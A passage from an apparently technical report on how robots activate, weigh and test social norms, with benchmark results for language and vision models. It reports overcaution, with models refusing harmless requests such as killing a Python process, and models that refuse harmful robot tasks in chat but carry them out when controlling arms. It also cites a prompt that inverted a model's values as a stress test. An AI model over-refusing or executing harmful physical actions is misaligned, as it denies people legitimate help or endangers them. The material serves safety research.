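Conditions and exceptions also fail in opposite ways when the robot overlooks something. A ban with an exception for fallen patients still applies if the robot doesn't notice that a patient has fallen, but a ban that applies only in libraries has no effect if the robot doesn't notice that it is in one. The designer should therefore limit a norm with exceptions if it is dangerous to drop by mistake, and with narrow conditions if it is dangerous to keep by mistake.

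### Norms that apply but lose

Suppose a robot on a hospital ward uses its loudspeaker to call for help for a fallen patient. This doesn't violate the library's ban on loudspeakers, which doesn't apply on the ward. If patients in the neighbouring rooms are asleep, "speak softly" does apply, and the call violates it. The call is still right because helping the fallen patient matters more.

Since "speak softly" is still in force, the robot should keep the announcement short and no louder than necessary. It may also have to make amends to the people it wakes, which it wouldn't if the norm didn't apply. Governatori and colleagues represent such obligations as a sequence of duties: a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else 10%. The robot's sequence might be "speak softly, or else explain the noise to anyone woken".

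*An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) offers a formal way to distinguish unusual situations from bad ones, which a single ranking could confuse. It ranks possible situations separately by how ideal and how normal they are. A duty affects the ranking of only the most normal situations in which people fulfil it or fail to. For example, a duty to be quiet at night ranks a quiet night above a noisy one, but has no bearing on a night when the ward is on fire.

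Before weighing two norms, the robot should check that they conflict. Olson and colleagues discuss someone who says "you must cook on Monday" and also that helping to cook in the morning is optional. They argue that these norms don't conflict, because a duty to cook doesn't include a duty to cook in each possible way. Other researchers had treated the case as a conflict that the more specific norm wins. Likewise, a duty to call for help doesn't require a loudspeaker. If a call button is within reach, the robot can press it and fulfil the duty without waking the neighbours. Prohibitions are different, since a ban on making noise covers every way of making it, including singing and shouting.

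### Choosing the least costly violation

When norms really do conflict, a robot can compare their deontic force, or how strongly each one prescribes or prohibits an action. Malle and colleagues give the example of a robot that might lie to save someone's life, because the prescription to save a life is much stronger than the prohibition on lying. They would put the robot's practical aims on the same scale, for instance by treating "be efficient" as a mild prescription with a force of 0.3. The robot would then look for a plan that reaches its goal while violating the norms as little as possible.

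Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give a full method for such a calculation. They write norms in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. The rule against interrupting people becomes "always: if a person is talking, do not talk until they have stopped". Each norm also has a weight that represents its importance. The method then works as follows:

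1. The program turns each norm into an automaton, a small device that tracks step by step whether the robot is following the norm.
2. It combines these automata with a Markov decision process for the task.
3. At every step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and also decides whether to keep or suspend each norm.
4. If it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton stays where it was, as if the step hadn't happened, and the robot incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight.
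5. The program looks for the policy with the lowest expected total. Later costs count for less, because each step multiplies them by a further 0.99.

The robot can therefore break a norm briefly and then follow it again. In standard deontic logic, by contrast, two conflicting duties imply that everything is obligatory, which gives the robot no guidance.

The test used a simulated vacuum cleaner in two rooms that it shared with a person. Its norms were to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to talk to people while they are speaking (5), not to get damaged (200) and not to let people get injured (40,000). In the simplest scenario, the robot had only the cleaning norm, and the person kept making messes. It interrupted its cleaning now and then to recharge, because an empty battery would have stopped it from ever cleaning again. The other three scenarios involved conflicts:

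| Situation | Cost of each option | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries up in three steps | Wait: 2.97. Vacuum: 200 | Wait |
| Broken glass, with no way to warn the person | Ignore it for one step: at least 5,001. Vacuum: 200 | Vacuum |
| Broken glass, while the person is on the phone in the other room | Warn the person and leave the glass: 103.96. Vacuum: 200 | Interrupt the call |

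The first penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, for three steps with a dirty floor. In the second scenario, the person has a 12.5% chance of walking into the glass at each step, so the injury norm adds 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,000. In the third, the robot takes one step to reach the person, who has a 0.8 probability of still being on the phone. The penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and the penalty for leaving the floor dirty forever is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

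These choices are sensible, but the last one depends on the discount factor of 0.99. With 0.995, the penalty for leaving the glass would be 200 instead of 100 and the total penalty for warning the person would be about 204, so the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

The weights matter just as much, and they range much more widely than deontic force does. One injury counts as much as 40,000 steps with a dirty floor. Deontic force has a maximum of 1, so four violations of a norm with a force of 0.3 add up to more than one violation of the strongest possible norm. If a designer simply added up forces, the robot might hurt someone to avoid four small delays.

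Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the weights themselves. Their follow-up, *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, proposes learning the weights from demonstrations by finding those whose best policy comes closest to the behaviour the robot observes.

The method also assumes that the robot knows the probable results of all its actions, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms, each ordinary action has 16 combinations of norms to keep or suspend, and with 20 norms it has more than a million. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that future work could find ways to identify the norms likely to be relevant, which is what activation is supposed to do. But their method doesn't test whether the norms it receives apply.

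### How a false norm corrupts the calculation

Suppose the hospital robot uses violation penalties when the patient falls. The penalties, invented for this example, are 100 for each minute without help and 20 for waking the neighbours. The robot can use the loudspeaker at once or drive for three minutes to the nurses' station.

| Violation | Use the loudspeaker | Drive to the nurses |
|---|---|---|
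| Leaving the patient without help | 0 | 300 |
| Waking the neighbours | 20 | 0 |
| Total without the library ban | 20 | 300 |
| Breaking the library ban | 500 | 0 |
| Total with the library ban | 520 | 300 |

The robot calls for help without the ban, but when the ban is included at a weight of 500, it leaves the patient on the floor and drives away. The arithmetic is correct, and a person checking only the totals couldn't tell that the ban is a norm for libraries.

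The ban changes the decision only if its weight is more than 280, the difference between the two original totals. If its weight were 50, the robot would still use the loudspeaker. A false norm with a low weight therefore does harm mainly when the options have close totals, while one with a high weight can reverse even a clear decision.

The designer could limit the damage by multiplying each norm's weight by the check's probability that the norm applies. If the check leaves a 2% chance that the robot is in a library, the ban adds only 10 to the penalty for using the loudspeaker, and the robot calls for help. Multiplying by the ban's activation of 0.675 instead would add 337.5, and the robot would still drive away.

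### When to ask and when to refuse

Malle and colleagues suggest that the robot leave the decision to a person when a goal falls outside the prescriptions of its context. The robot should also ask when it can't test an important condition, or when the best options are almost equally good.

In their 2020 methodology, Malle and colleagues propose a hard limit on trade-offs, such as a deontic force of 0.5, below which the robot has to consult a supervisor before trading one norm against another. They don't specify which norm's force they mean. The limit makes more sense if it applies to the prescription that would justify a violation. It can hardly apply to the prohibition being violated, because all prohibitions have negative values on their scale. The robot could then wake the neighbours to follow the norm "call for help", which might have a force of 0.9, but it would have to ask before waking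 them for efficiency, at 0.3.

Even on this reading, the limit doesn't protect against false norms. If "evacuate the patient" became active by mistake with a force of 1, it would pass easily, and the robot might pull a patient out of bed without asking anyone. The robot should apply the limit only to prescriptions that have passed the applicability check, and ask someone about strong prescriptions whose conditions it couldn't test.

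Asking takes time. When a patient has fallen, the robot should call for help first and answer questions later. If it asks a nurse something on each of 1,000 night visits, the nurses will soon stop listening. It should ask only when the answer could change what it does and waiting is safe.

A robot should refuse an order that an applicable prohibition forbids and no stronger norm justifies. If a visitor tells it to photograph a sleeping patient, it should decline, much as Jackson and colleagues' robot rejected the command in the washroom. The refusal should state both the norm and the condition behind it, for example that the robot may not take pictures because a patient is asleep. A nurse can then correct the robot if the "patient" is a training mannequin. When the robot isn't sure that a prohibition applies, it should ask instead of refusing, and do nothing irreversible until it has an answer.

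### What to record

If the robot is to explain its decisions later, the log of cues and links needs four further entries for each one:

- the conditions the robot tested, the evidence it used, and whether it accepted the norm, rejected it or couldn't tell
- the options it compared and the cost of each
- the norms it broke, and the norm that justified breaking them
- the people it asked or refused, and what they replied

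The robot has to make these entries as it acts. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, the robot reconsiders at every step which norms it suspended in the past and chooses the version of its history with the lowest total penalty. This is useful for planning, but an explanation reconstructed later might not match the robot's reasons when it acted.

The robot should also log the norms it rejects. Otherwise, a designer couldn't tell a wrongly rejected norm from one that never became active, and the two faults need different repairs. Suppose a nurse asks why the robot used its loudspeaker in the chapel. If the loudspeaker ban is logged as rejected because the chapel isn't a library, the designer should widen the ban's condition. If the ban isn't in the log at all, the designer should add a cue or a link. If the robot accepted the ban but gave it too little weight, a teacher can correct the weight.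 Malle and colleagues expect people to be able to say at least which of two actions is worse.

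## Using language and vision models to select norms

The applicability check needs facts, such as whether a patient is asleep or whether the robot is on a ward. Designers used to need a separate detector for each fact. A vision-language model, which is a neural network that takes images and text and replies in text, can now report many of them in plain words. It can also take over part or all of the selection, in three ways:

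- In context naming, the model looks at the camera image and names the context, such as "patient's room at night, patient asleep". A norm base then supplies the norms for that context.
- In norm retrieval, a program searches a large collection of written norms for those closest in meaning to a description of the scene. A language model then plans with those norms in its prompt, the text it receives as input.
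- In direct judgement, the model receives the scene and a proposed action and answers whether the action is acceptable, with or without written rules to consult.

### Recognising who is doing what

All three designs depend on recognising relations, such as who is doing what and in which role. In 2019, Malle and colleagues considered this out of reach, partly because these relations unfold over different lengths of time.

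Current models can recognise many of these relations. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) tested models by having them control a simulated household robot through 750 scored episodes. In one episode, a man tells the robot that a blue cup contains wine, and a young child then mistakes the wine for juice and asks for some. The robot has to connect the cup, the man's remark and the child's age. It passes only if it moves the cup out of her reach, because she could still take the wine if it only refused. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 83.5% of all episodes, while the much older GPT-4o passed 24.3%.

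The newest models did worst when several people had different knowledge or competing wishes, passing 62% to 77% of those episodes. The simulator made recognition easier than it would be in a real home by giving the robot each speaker's identity and still images instead of continuous video.

An earlier test, *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that models have more trouble with the norms than with the images. It has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 first-person videos. For each question, the model chooses the most appropriate of five possible next actions, chooses the best reason for it, and marks every action that would be sensible. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so the duty to help conflicts with the need to stay safe. The best answer is to get to dry ground first.

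People chose both the right action and the right reason 92.4% of the time. The best model in the original test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, and always giving the same answer would score 25.3%. Rezaei and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to mistakes about norms and less than 25% to mistakes in perception. That split is rough, since a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what caused its answer. The scores also don't show how often a robot would misbehave, because the questions deliberately involve conflicts and exclude those a model could answer without the video.

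*EgoGapBench* (2026) reports a more specific weakness. Models often confused what someone in the scene was doing with what the wearer of the camera should do. The test used 543 of these questions, with an extra answer added to each. When the extra answer was an action visible in the same video instead of a random action from another video, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 42.4% in one comparison and from 62.6% to 32.4% in another. The models chose the visible action 35.0% and 51.6% of the time, respectively.

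On the ward, a robot with this weakness might see a doctor lift a patient's blanket and conclude that it may do the same. It would have recognised the blanket, the doctor and the action, but ignored that the permission depends on being a doctor. The 2019 claim is therefore out of date about what models can recognise, but a robot still can't rely on a model to use the relation that decides which norm applies.

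### Retrieving norms by similarity

A robot that retrieves norms needs a collection to search. *NormBank* (2023) is an early one, with about 150,000 entries organised by the situations in which they apply. It includes contrast sets, which show how the same behaviour can be acceptable in some conditions but not in others. For example, drinking wine might be acceptable for a dinner guest, but not for one who is driving home. *NormBank* includes no data on how quickly its entries go out of date.

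Most retrieval programs compare texts by meaning. On the ward, the process works like this:

1. A vision-language model describes the scene and the task: "A dim, quiet room at night. A person is lying still. Deliver water."
2. A second model converts the description into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, and has already converted every stored norm in this way.
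3. The program compares the description s with each norm r by calculating the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

similarity(s, r) = (s · r) / (|s| × |r|)

4. It passes the most similar norms to the planner.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning. Suppose instead that there are only three, which measure how much a text is about quiet, illness and sound equipment. The description above is (3, 1, 0). After the patient falls and the robot considers calling for help over the loudspeaker, the description becomes (1, 2, 3). With invented vectors for three norms, the results are:

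| Stored norm | Vector | Similarity on arrival | Similarity after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim your display near sleeping people | (2, 1, 0) | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Keep silent and never use the loudspeaker | (3, 0, 1) | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| If a patient falls, call for help over the loudspeaker | (0, 2, 3) | 0.18 | 0.96 |

If the program retrieves two norms at a time, it retrieves the library's loudspeaker ban both on arrival and after the fall. On arrival, the ban scores high because libraries and wards are both quiet. After the fall, it stays in the top two because it mentions the loudspeaker. Neither reason bears on whether the ban applies on a ward. The planner again receives a ban that conflicts with the call for help, the same error that the links between norms caused.

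The planner may still detect the error if the stored text begins "In a library", but it cannot if someone cut those words when adding the norm to the collection. Retrieval therefore needs the applicability check as much as a network does.

### What happened when a planner received retrieved norms

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether retrieved norms change what a simulated robot does. In each of 550 scenes, the robot can reach its goal by either following or breaking a norm. For example, it can use a crosswalk or walk straight across the road. The instruction doesn't mention the norm. Without help, three models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%.

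Zhao and colleagues then gave one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, different kinds of extra information:

| Extra information | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms retrieved from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A cue that a small model wrote from the image | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
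| The relevant facts of the scene, written by a person | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Giving the planner five retrieved norms helped much less than naming a broad category. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the planner finds it harder to identify the relevant evidence in a scene than to access knowledge of norms. But a person who writes down that a tap is running, and leaves out the colour of the walls, has already done much of the selecting. Zhao and colleagues also didn't check whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, so the search may have missed the relevant norms, or the planner may have ignored them.

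These results show missed norms more clearly than false activations. If the search had often returned prohibitions that blocked the task, the robot should have reached its goal less often than with no help, but it reached it more often. The loudspeaker example therefore remains a prediction about retrieval, as it was about links.

Rezaei and colleagues had more success with retrieval. They gave GPT-4o five examples from EgoNormia that resembled the situation in the question, and its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%. Random examples raised it only to 41.3%, so the similarity mattered. But the score for marking all the sensible actions fell from 59.6% to 56.2%, so the examples may have helped the model find the best action but also led it to rule out others that were fine.

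The two studies' results may differ because one retrieved general norms and the other retrieved examples. A general norm specifies what to do when a condition holds, but the planner still has to recognize that the condition holds. An example shows which details mattered in a similar scene. A designer could test this explanation on the ward by storing each norm with two or three scenes where it applies and one where it seems to apply but doesn't.

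### Where the comparison with spreading activation stops

Retrieval can make the same mistake as spreading activation, but it usually ends after one comparison. Retrieving the loudspeaker ban doesn't lead the program to retrieve "do not bring in drinks" unless it uses the ban to start another search. The basic method therefore avoids problems with chains, loops and leftover activation.

A plain search also returns a fixed number of norms. If it returns five when only one applies, the planner gets at least four that don't, and if ten apply, the search misses at least five. The designer can set a minimum similarity, but a similarity of 0.9 doesn't mean there is a 90% probability that the norm applies.

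Links in a network can be one-way, so a designer can let "speak softly" activate "dim your display" without letting "dim your display" activate "speak softly". Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, unlike the word associations behind people's false memories.

Retrieval errors are also harder to correct without side effects than errors in a network, where an engineer can weaken the link from dim light to one norm. Retrieval has no such link because the description becomes a single vector before the search begins. The engineer can rewrite the norm or filter the results by place, but retraining the model that produces the vectors could change the ranking of every norm.

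Some programs combine similarity with other signals. In the memory system of Kim and colleagues' household robot, each search returns five entries that match the query most closely and five that favour the most recent day. Favouring recent entries has a similar effect to ACT-R's base level. It helps when a resident changes their drink order, but it would put the evacuation norm at the same disadvantage as in ACT-R.

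The comparison fits direct judgement even less well. Engineers also call the output of each unit in a neural network an "activation", but these units don't usually stand for single norms, so a high value inside the model doesn't mean that a norm such as "speak softly" is active in the sense used so far.

### Judging actions against a constitution

A model that judges actions directly can consult a list of written rules. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call such a list a constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They put it at the start of the model's prompt, and the model then answers whether an instruction violates it. They argue that people can read, discuss and edit these rules, and that a shared constitution can make different models behave more alike.

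"Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety" describes a way to produce many of the rules automatically. One model generates a hazard to add to an ordinary photograph, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator adds it. The first model then generates several contexts for the picture, along with instructions for a robot and rules to prevent bad outcomes. For example, a robot may be right to pick up the chainsaw when demolishing a wooden structure but not when clearing a dining table. These scenes, together with cases based on hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas, form the ASIMOV benchmark, which is used to compare a model's answers with people's.

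The constitution that did best overall raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with people only slightly, from 83.6% without a constitution to 87.7%. The gain was much larger when the prompt corrupted the model's judgement by telling it to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. Agreement then rose from 33.6% to 80.9%. The published top score of 84.3% is the average of the normal and reversed conditions. The comparison is not quite fair to the model without a constitution, because it was given a vaguer question about whether the instruction was undesirable.

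The winning constitution has 128 rules and about 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel. A model expanded it by inventing cases in which following a rule would be wrong, then amending the rule to cover them. For instance, a ban on injuring people would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires it to minimise harm. This process automates some of the work of writing exceptions, but it doesn't always raise scores. Five rounds raised the average score of one 32-rule constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, while ten rounds lowered the average for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics from 75.1% to 67.7%.

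A rule in the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The successor benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0 (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*), includes 164 images with stated physical limits. For example, a model might have to point to the objects its robot can lift, given that the robot can't lift more than 20 kg. Models from September 2025 broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Most social norms don't require a robot to guess an object's weight from a picture, so these rates don't apply to the ward. But a robot can also fail to apply "speak softly near sleeping people" because it doesn't recognise that someone is asleep.

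The models were also better at recognising danger in text than in video. On written scenarios, the three largest models identified the type of risk 92.3% of the time on average. On video, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. A robot gets its information mainly from cameras, so a test that describes the ward in words may overstate how well the robot will do there. Extra training and longer reasoning before answering both reduced violations of the physical limits.

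Google DeepMind doesn't rely on this kind of judgement alone. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of safety, from reasoning about the scene to separate low-level systems that prevent collisions. According to *ARC* (2026), Google DeepMind added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. *ARC* objects that the test doesn't establish what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site. A hospital would still have to supply its own rules on who may enter which room or photograph whom.

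### Refusing harmless requests

Language models sometimes apply a prohibition in the wrong context, refusing harmless requests because they contain alarming words. XSTest, a test that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, measures this with 250 safe requests that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. A model should explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, but not how to kill a person. If it refuses both, the word "kill" probably triggered the refusal. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe requests.

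That figure is for a 2023 model used in chat. For robots, the evidence so far is mostly single cases. Sermanet and colleagues connected a model with a constitution to a live video call, where people showed it objects on a table and asked whether an action was allowed. In one session, it correctly allowed using a knife on a banana and rejected using it on a hand. In another, it classified cutting a banana as a violation of a rule about fragile items. A banana is easy to damage, so it fits the rule's wording, but the rule is meant to protect things that people want to keep whole.

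Tests with dangerous instructions show that a model's refusals can also depend on whether it is chatting or controlling a robot. The *RoboHarm* set of such instructions includes tasks with a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that models refused 73% of the requests when a user made them in text, and 84% when the text described a robot. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they refused 18% to 25%, depending on the method of control. On a physical robot, six models refused in 18% of 612 trials. The models mostly had the knowledge to refuse, but it didn't affect their actions.

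The doll is an exception. Two Claude models refused none of 20 text requests involving it, yet the models together refused 18 of 35 trials under one method of robot control. *Inspect Robots* (2026) also found that four of six models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. Seeing a human shape may trigger a prohibition on hurting people, even though a doll can't be hurt. But people may have good reasons not to want a robot that mutilates dolls, so this isn't a clear case of false activation.

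A robot that is unsure whether a task is safe can ask someone or look again before refusing, and a test that records only whether it complies or refuses would miss this useful response. In half of its toaster trials on the physical robot, one version of GPT-6 Astra refused because it "cannot verify that the toaster is unplugged and cool", which is a sensible reason to check first. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) treats accept-or-refuse judgements as insufficient for assessing robots, and its test includes the choice between recovering alone and handing over to a person.

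*CATWAY* (2026) adds that most methods for deciding when a robot should ask for help don't connect their thresholds to the costs of errors. This connection is simple to make. Suppose that wrongly carrying out a forbidden request costs 20, wrongly refusing a permitted one costs 4, and asking costs 1 and always gets the right answer. If p is the probability that the prohibition applies, the expected costs are:

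- acting: 20p
- refusing: 4(1 − p)
- asking: 1

The robot should act if p is below 0.05, refuse if p is above 0.75, and ask in between. If the designer sets no penalty for wrong refusals, the robot never has a reason to ask, because it can always refuse without penalty. *CATWAY* cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused, so wrong refusals should carry a penalty. That preference doesn't justify trying something dangerous, which the much larger penalty of 20 is meant to prevent.

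### Combining models with explicit norms

The designs differ from an explicit network mainly in how many situations they cover and how easily people can find and correct their errors:

| | Explicit network | Context naming | Norm retrieval | Direct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Stored norms and linked cues | Unfamiliar scenes, but only stored norms | Any norm in the collection that the search finds | Situations for which nobody wrote a norm |
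| What people can inspect | Every link and weight | The label and its norm set | The retrieved norms and their scores | The verdict, and any reason the model gives |
| How to correct it | Change a link or a norm | Correct the label or the norm set | Rewrite a norm or filter the results | Change the prompt or retrain the model |
| Consistency | The same cues and starting state give the same result | Depends on the label | Depends on how the model words the description | Can depend on wording and on the method of control |

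The strongest argument for learned models is that they can cover situations the designer didn't foresee. If there is a birthday party on a hospital ward, for example, the model has probably learned something about both parties and hospitals. But a robot can fail to use what its model has learned. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, the robot used dishes and should have washed them afterwards. The three models tested reached the stated goal 64.7% of the time but never washed the dishes. When the prompt stated the rule, they followed it 42.7% of the time.

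This suggests using the model to interpret the scene and an explicit norm base to supply the rules. Zhao and colleagues built part of such a system with NormPredictor, a small vision-language model trained to describe the relevant evidence in an image and suggest a norm. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, and the planner's compliance rose from 21.6% to 50.2%. When NormPredictor received only the goal, compliance fell to 36.7% and the robot reached its goal only 31.6% of the time, so the image was important for finding norms that fitted the scene. But NormPredictor generates its own norms, so it can suggest a rule that no community holds, which selecting from a norm base would prevent.

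Models can also follow explicit rules that differ from common practice. In one part of LUDIUS, the robot receives a family's written household rules for celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. The six newest commercial models passed between 77% and 87% of these episodes. In a separate check, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for example by requiring the robot to serve children before elders. Seven models had passed 57 of the 77 original trials, and they passed 56 of those 57 with the rules reversed. A hospital could therefore change a robot's behaviour by editing a sentence, at least when the robot has only a few rules and all of them apply. The check doesn't show whether the models could find the right rule among thousands.

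A hybrid robot on the ward could work as follows:

1. The vision-language model answers specific questions about the scene, such as "Is anyone asleep?", with "yes", "no" or "unknown".
2. The norm base supplies the norms of the context, and a similarity search adds others that might apply.
3. A separate program tests the conditions of each norm against the model's answers, the robot's map and its clock.
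4. The planner receives the norms that pass. The program, not the language model, blocks any plan that violates an applicable prohibition unless a stronger norm justifies it.

The last step matters because even when Gemini 3 Pro was given the rule, it broke the rule in about 30% of NormAct's scenes. The robot that refused to take pictures in the washroom used a planner that enforced norms this way. With the hybrid, people wouldn't need to list every place in advance, but the program could enforce only norms whose actions and conditions were precise enough to test.

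The third step uses the map as well as the model's answers because a model that mistakes the ward for a library will probably repeat the mistake when asked again. Rewording the question may reveal that the model is unsure, but it won't always. For facts no map contains, such as whether a patient is asleep, the designer could use a breathing sensor or ask a nurse.

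## Testing whether the right norms become active

A robot that delivers water quietly for a year may have wrongly activated the library's loudspeaker ban on every visit. A designer can't detect this error from the robot's behaviour alone, whichever mechanism selects the norms. A test therefore has to compare the norms the robot activates with the norms that apply, and score its actions separately.

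### A test procedure

For the hospital robot, the procedure could be:

1. Record what the robot's sensors detect on ordinary visits to the rooms where it will work, at all hours, and draw scenes from these recordings at random.
2. Have staff, patients and visitors mark which of the stored norms apply to the robot in each scene.
3. Replay the recordings to the robot's software and log which norms become active and which pass the applicability check.
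4. Count the hits (active norms that apply), the false activations and the missed norms.
5. Let the robot act in a simulation of each scene, and record whether it reaches its goal and whether it breaks a norm that applies.

The recordings should include what happened before the robot reached the room, because evaluators can't use a photograph to test norms that depend on earlier events, such as cleaning the gripper after touching an infectious patient.

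The recognition task described earlier is a good model for the marking. People should judge the whole list of norms, because they accept about half of the prescriptions taken from other scenes and would not have named most of these unprompted. At 1.5 seconds per norm, 500 norms take 12.5 minutes per scene, so ten people need about 83 hours in total for 40 scenes. Judging only the norms that the robot activated would save most of this time, but the test would then miss any norms that the robot should have activated and didn't.

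The markers shouldn't see what the robot did. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), people teaching a simulated healthcare robot adapted their teaching to its latest action and its progress so far. Markers may be influenced in a similar way and be more inclined to agree with a robot they have just watched perform well.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures what an agent thinks a norm is separately from how it acts. The agent joins a simulated community with an arbitrary rule, such as which door a café's customers must leave by. A red X marks anyone who breaks the rule. At each of 200 steps, the agent moves and also writes down what it thinks the rule is and how confident it is. It then has to apply its final answer in new episodes, where the shortest route always breaks the rule, so it can't comply by luck just by taking that route. The strongest language model completed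 its task without a violation in 55.3% of these episodes.

Li and colleagues also test a model after giving it the rule at the start. If it still breaks the rule, the problem is in following the norm rather than finding it. A hospital can do the same by rerunning the simulation with the norms that people marked in place of those the robot activated. Any remaining violations must come from the planner or the robot's movements.

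The simulation also needs tasks in which a false norm would make a difference, such as a visit during which a patient falls and the robot needs to use its loudspeaker. Zhao and colleagues store a verified solution for each scene, which proves that the robot can reach the goal without breaking the norm. But they score only one norm per scene, so a planner that had activated a dozen false norms would still get a perfect score if none of them affected its route.

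Tests also need to score reaching the goal separately from violating norms. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) trained simulated agents to reach a goal while avoiding prohibited rooms. Under one style of teaching, agents that gave little weight to future rewards committed few violations but hardly ever reached the goal, so a test that counted only violations would have ranked them among the best.

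### When almost no stored norm applies

Even a low rate of false activation can produce mostly false norms, because so few of a robot's norms apply at any moment. In an invented example, a robot has 500 norms, of which 10 apply in the room it has entered. It activates 95% of the norms that apply and 5% of the others. On average, this gives:

- right norms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- wrong norms: 0.05 × 490 = 24.5
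- share of active norms that apply: 9.5 / (9.5 + 24.5) = 28%

The robot classifies 95% of its norms correctly, but nearly three out of four of the norms it activates don't apply. A robot that never activated any norm would classify about 98% correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore useless here, and the designer should report the share of active norms that apply and the share of applicable norms that the robot activates.

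If the false activation rate falls to 0.5% and the hit rate stays at 95%, the robot activates 2.45 wrong norms per room, and about 80% of its active norms apply. Raising the threshold isn't enough to achieve this, because the robot then misses more of the applicable norms. Suppose that the activations of applicable and inapplicable norms follow two bell curves of equal width. The original rates then correspond to a d′ (the distance between the curves' means, in standard deviations) of 3.3. If the designer raises the threshold until only 0.5% of the inapplicable norms pass, only 76% of the applicable ones pass, and the robot misses 2.4 norms per room instead of 0.5. Keeping the hit rate at 95% requires a d′ of 4.2 and therefore better evidence, such as another cue or a test of each norm's conditions.

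A larger norm base makes the problem worse. If the hospital adds 500 norms for other workplaces and the rates stay at 95% and 5%, the robot activates 49.5 wrong norms in the same room, and only 16% of its active norms apply.

Averages can also hide one dangerous norm. A ban that wrongly becomes active on one visit in 20 has about a 5% chance of never doing so in 60 test scenes. To be 95% confident that a ban wrongly becomes active on fewer than one visit in 1,000, the designer needs about 3,000 scenes without an error. Running that many scenes is feasible only in simulation, and is worth doing for bans that could block a call for help.

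### Scenes that expose each fault

Random scenes measure how often the robot makes errors. To find out why, the designer needs scenes built for the purpose.

Paired scenes differ in a single decisive cue. For example, one recording shows a patient asleep at night, and the other shows the same room with the bed empty. "Speak softly" should be active in the first scene but not in the second, unless someone else is asleep nearby. The decisive cue can also be the task. In *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026), which tests whether norms help language models work out which object a person means, a book on the ground is something to clean if the robot's task is cleaning. The designer should add control pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as a vase on the table, because a robot whose norms change with the vase has learned the wrong cue.

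Removing one cue at a time shows how much a norm depends on each. With the two sets of weights used earlier for "speak softly", and a threshold of 0.6, the results are:

| Cue removed | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0, active | 1.0, active |
| Bed | 0.75, active | 0.75, active |
| Dim light | 0.75, active | 0.85, active |
| Late hour | 0.75, active | 0.85, active |
| Closed eyes | 0.75, active | 0.55, inactive |

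With the unequal weights, the norm can't activate without closed eyes, which a designer might not notice from the weights alone. With the equal weights, the norm still activates when any one cue is missing, but it fails to activate in all six scenes that lack two. The designer should also test scenes where the eyes are hidden separately from scenes where they are open.

In a scene with mixed contexts, such as the birthday party on the ward, a robot that misses all the party norms but none of the ward norms has probably assigned the scene only one context label. Two active norms that conflict, such as "speak softly" and "sing along", can both be correct, since markers may well say that both apply.

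Leftover activation appears only when the robot moves quickly between rooms. In the earlier example, "speak softly" stayed active in the corridor for about a minute and a half, so a tester who waited two minutes before checking would have missed it. The robot should enter the same corridor once from a patient's room and once from the lift, with the log running throughout. If the cues are identical and the active norms differ, the difference comes from the previous room. That difference may be correct, as with the norm to clean the gripper. Such tours are practical with a physical robot. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) took a Pepper robot through several locations, where it learned to recognise each scene and asked a human partner about the norms there.

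The designer can find the effect of links between norms by replaying the same recording with the links switched off. Any norm that is no longer active had been activated through a link. On the ward, these would include "dim your display", which applies there, and the loudspeaker ban, which doesn't. The designer can then switch off one link at a time to identify which one activated each norm. If two norms activate each other, cutting the link in either direction should reduce both activations to what the cues and remaining links supply.

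### Setting the threshold by cost

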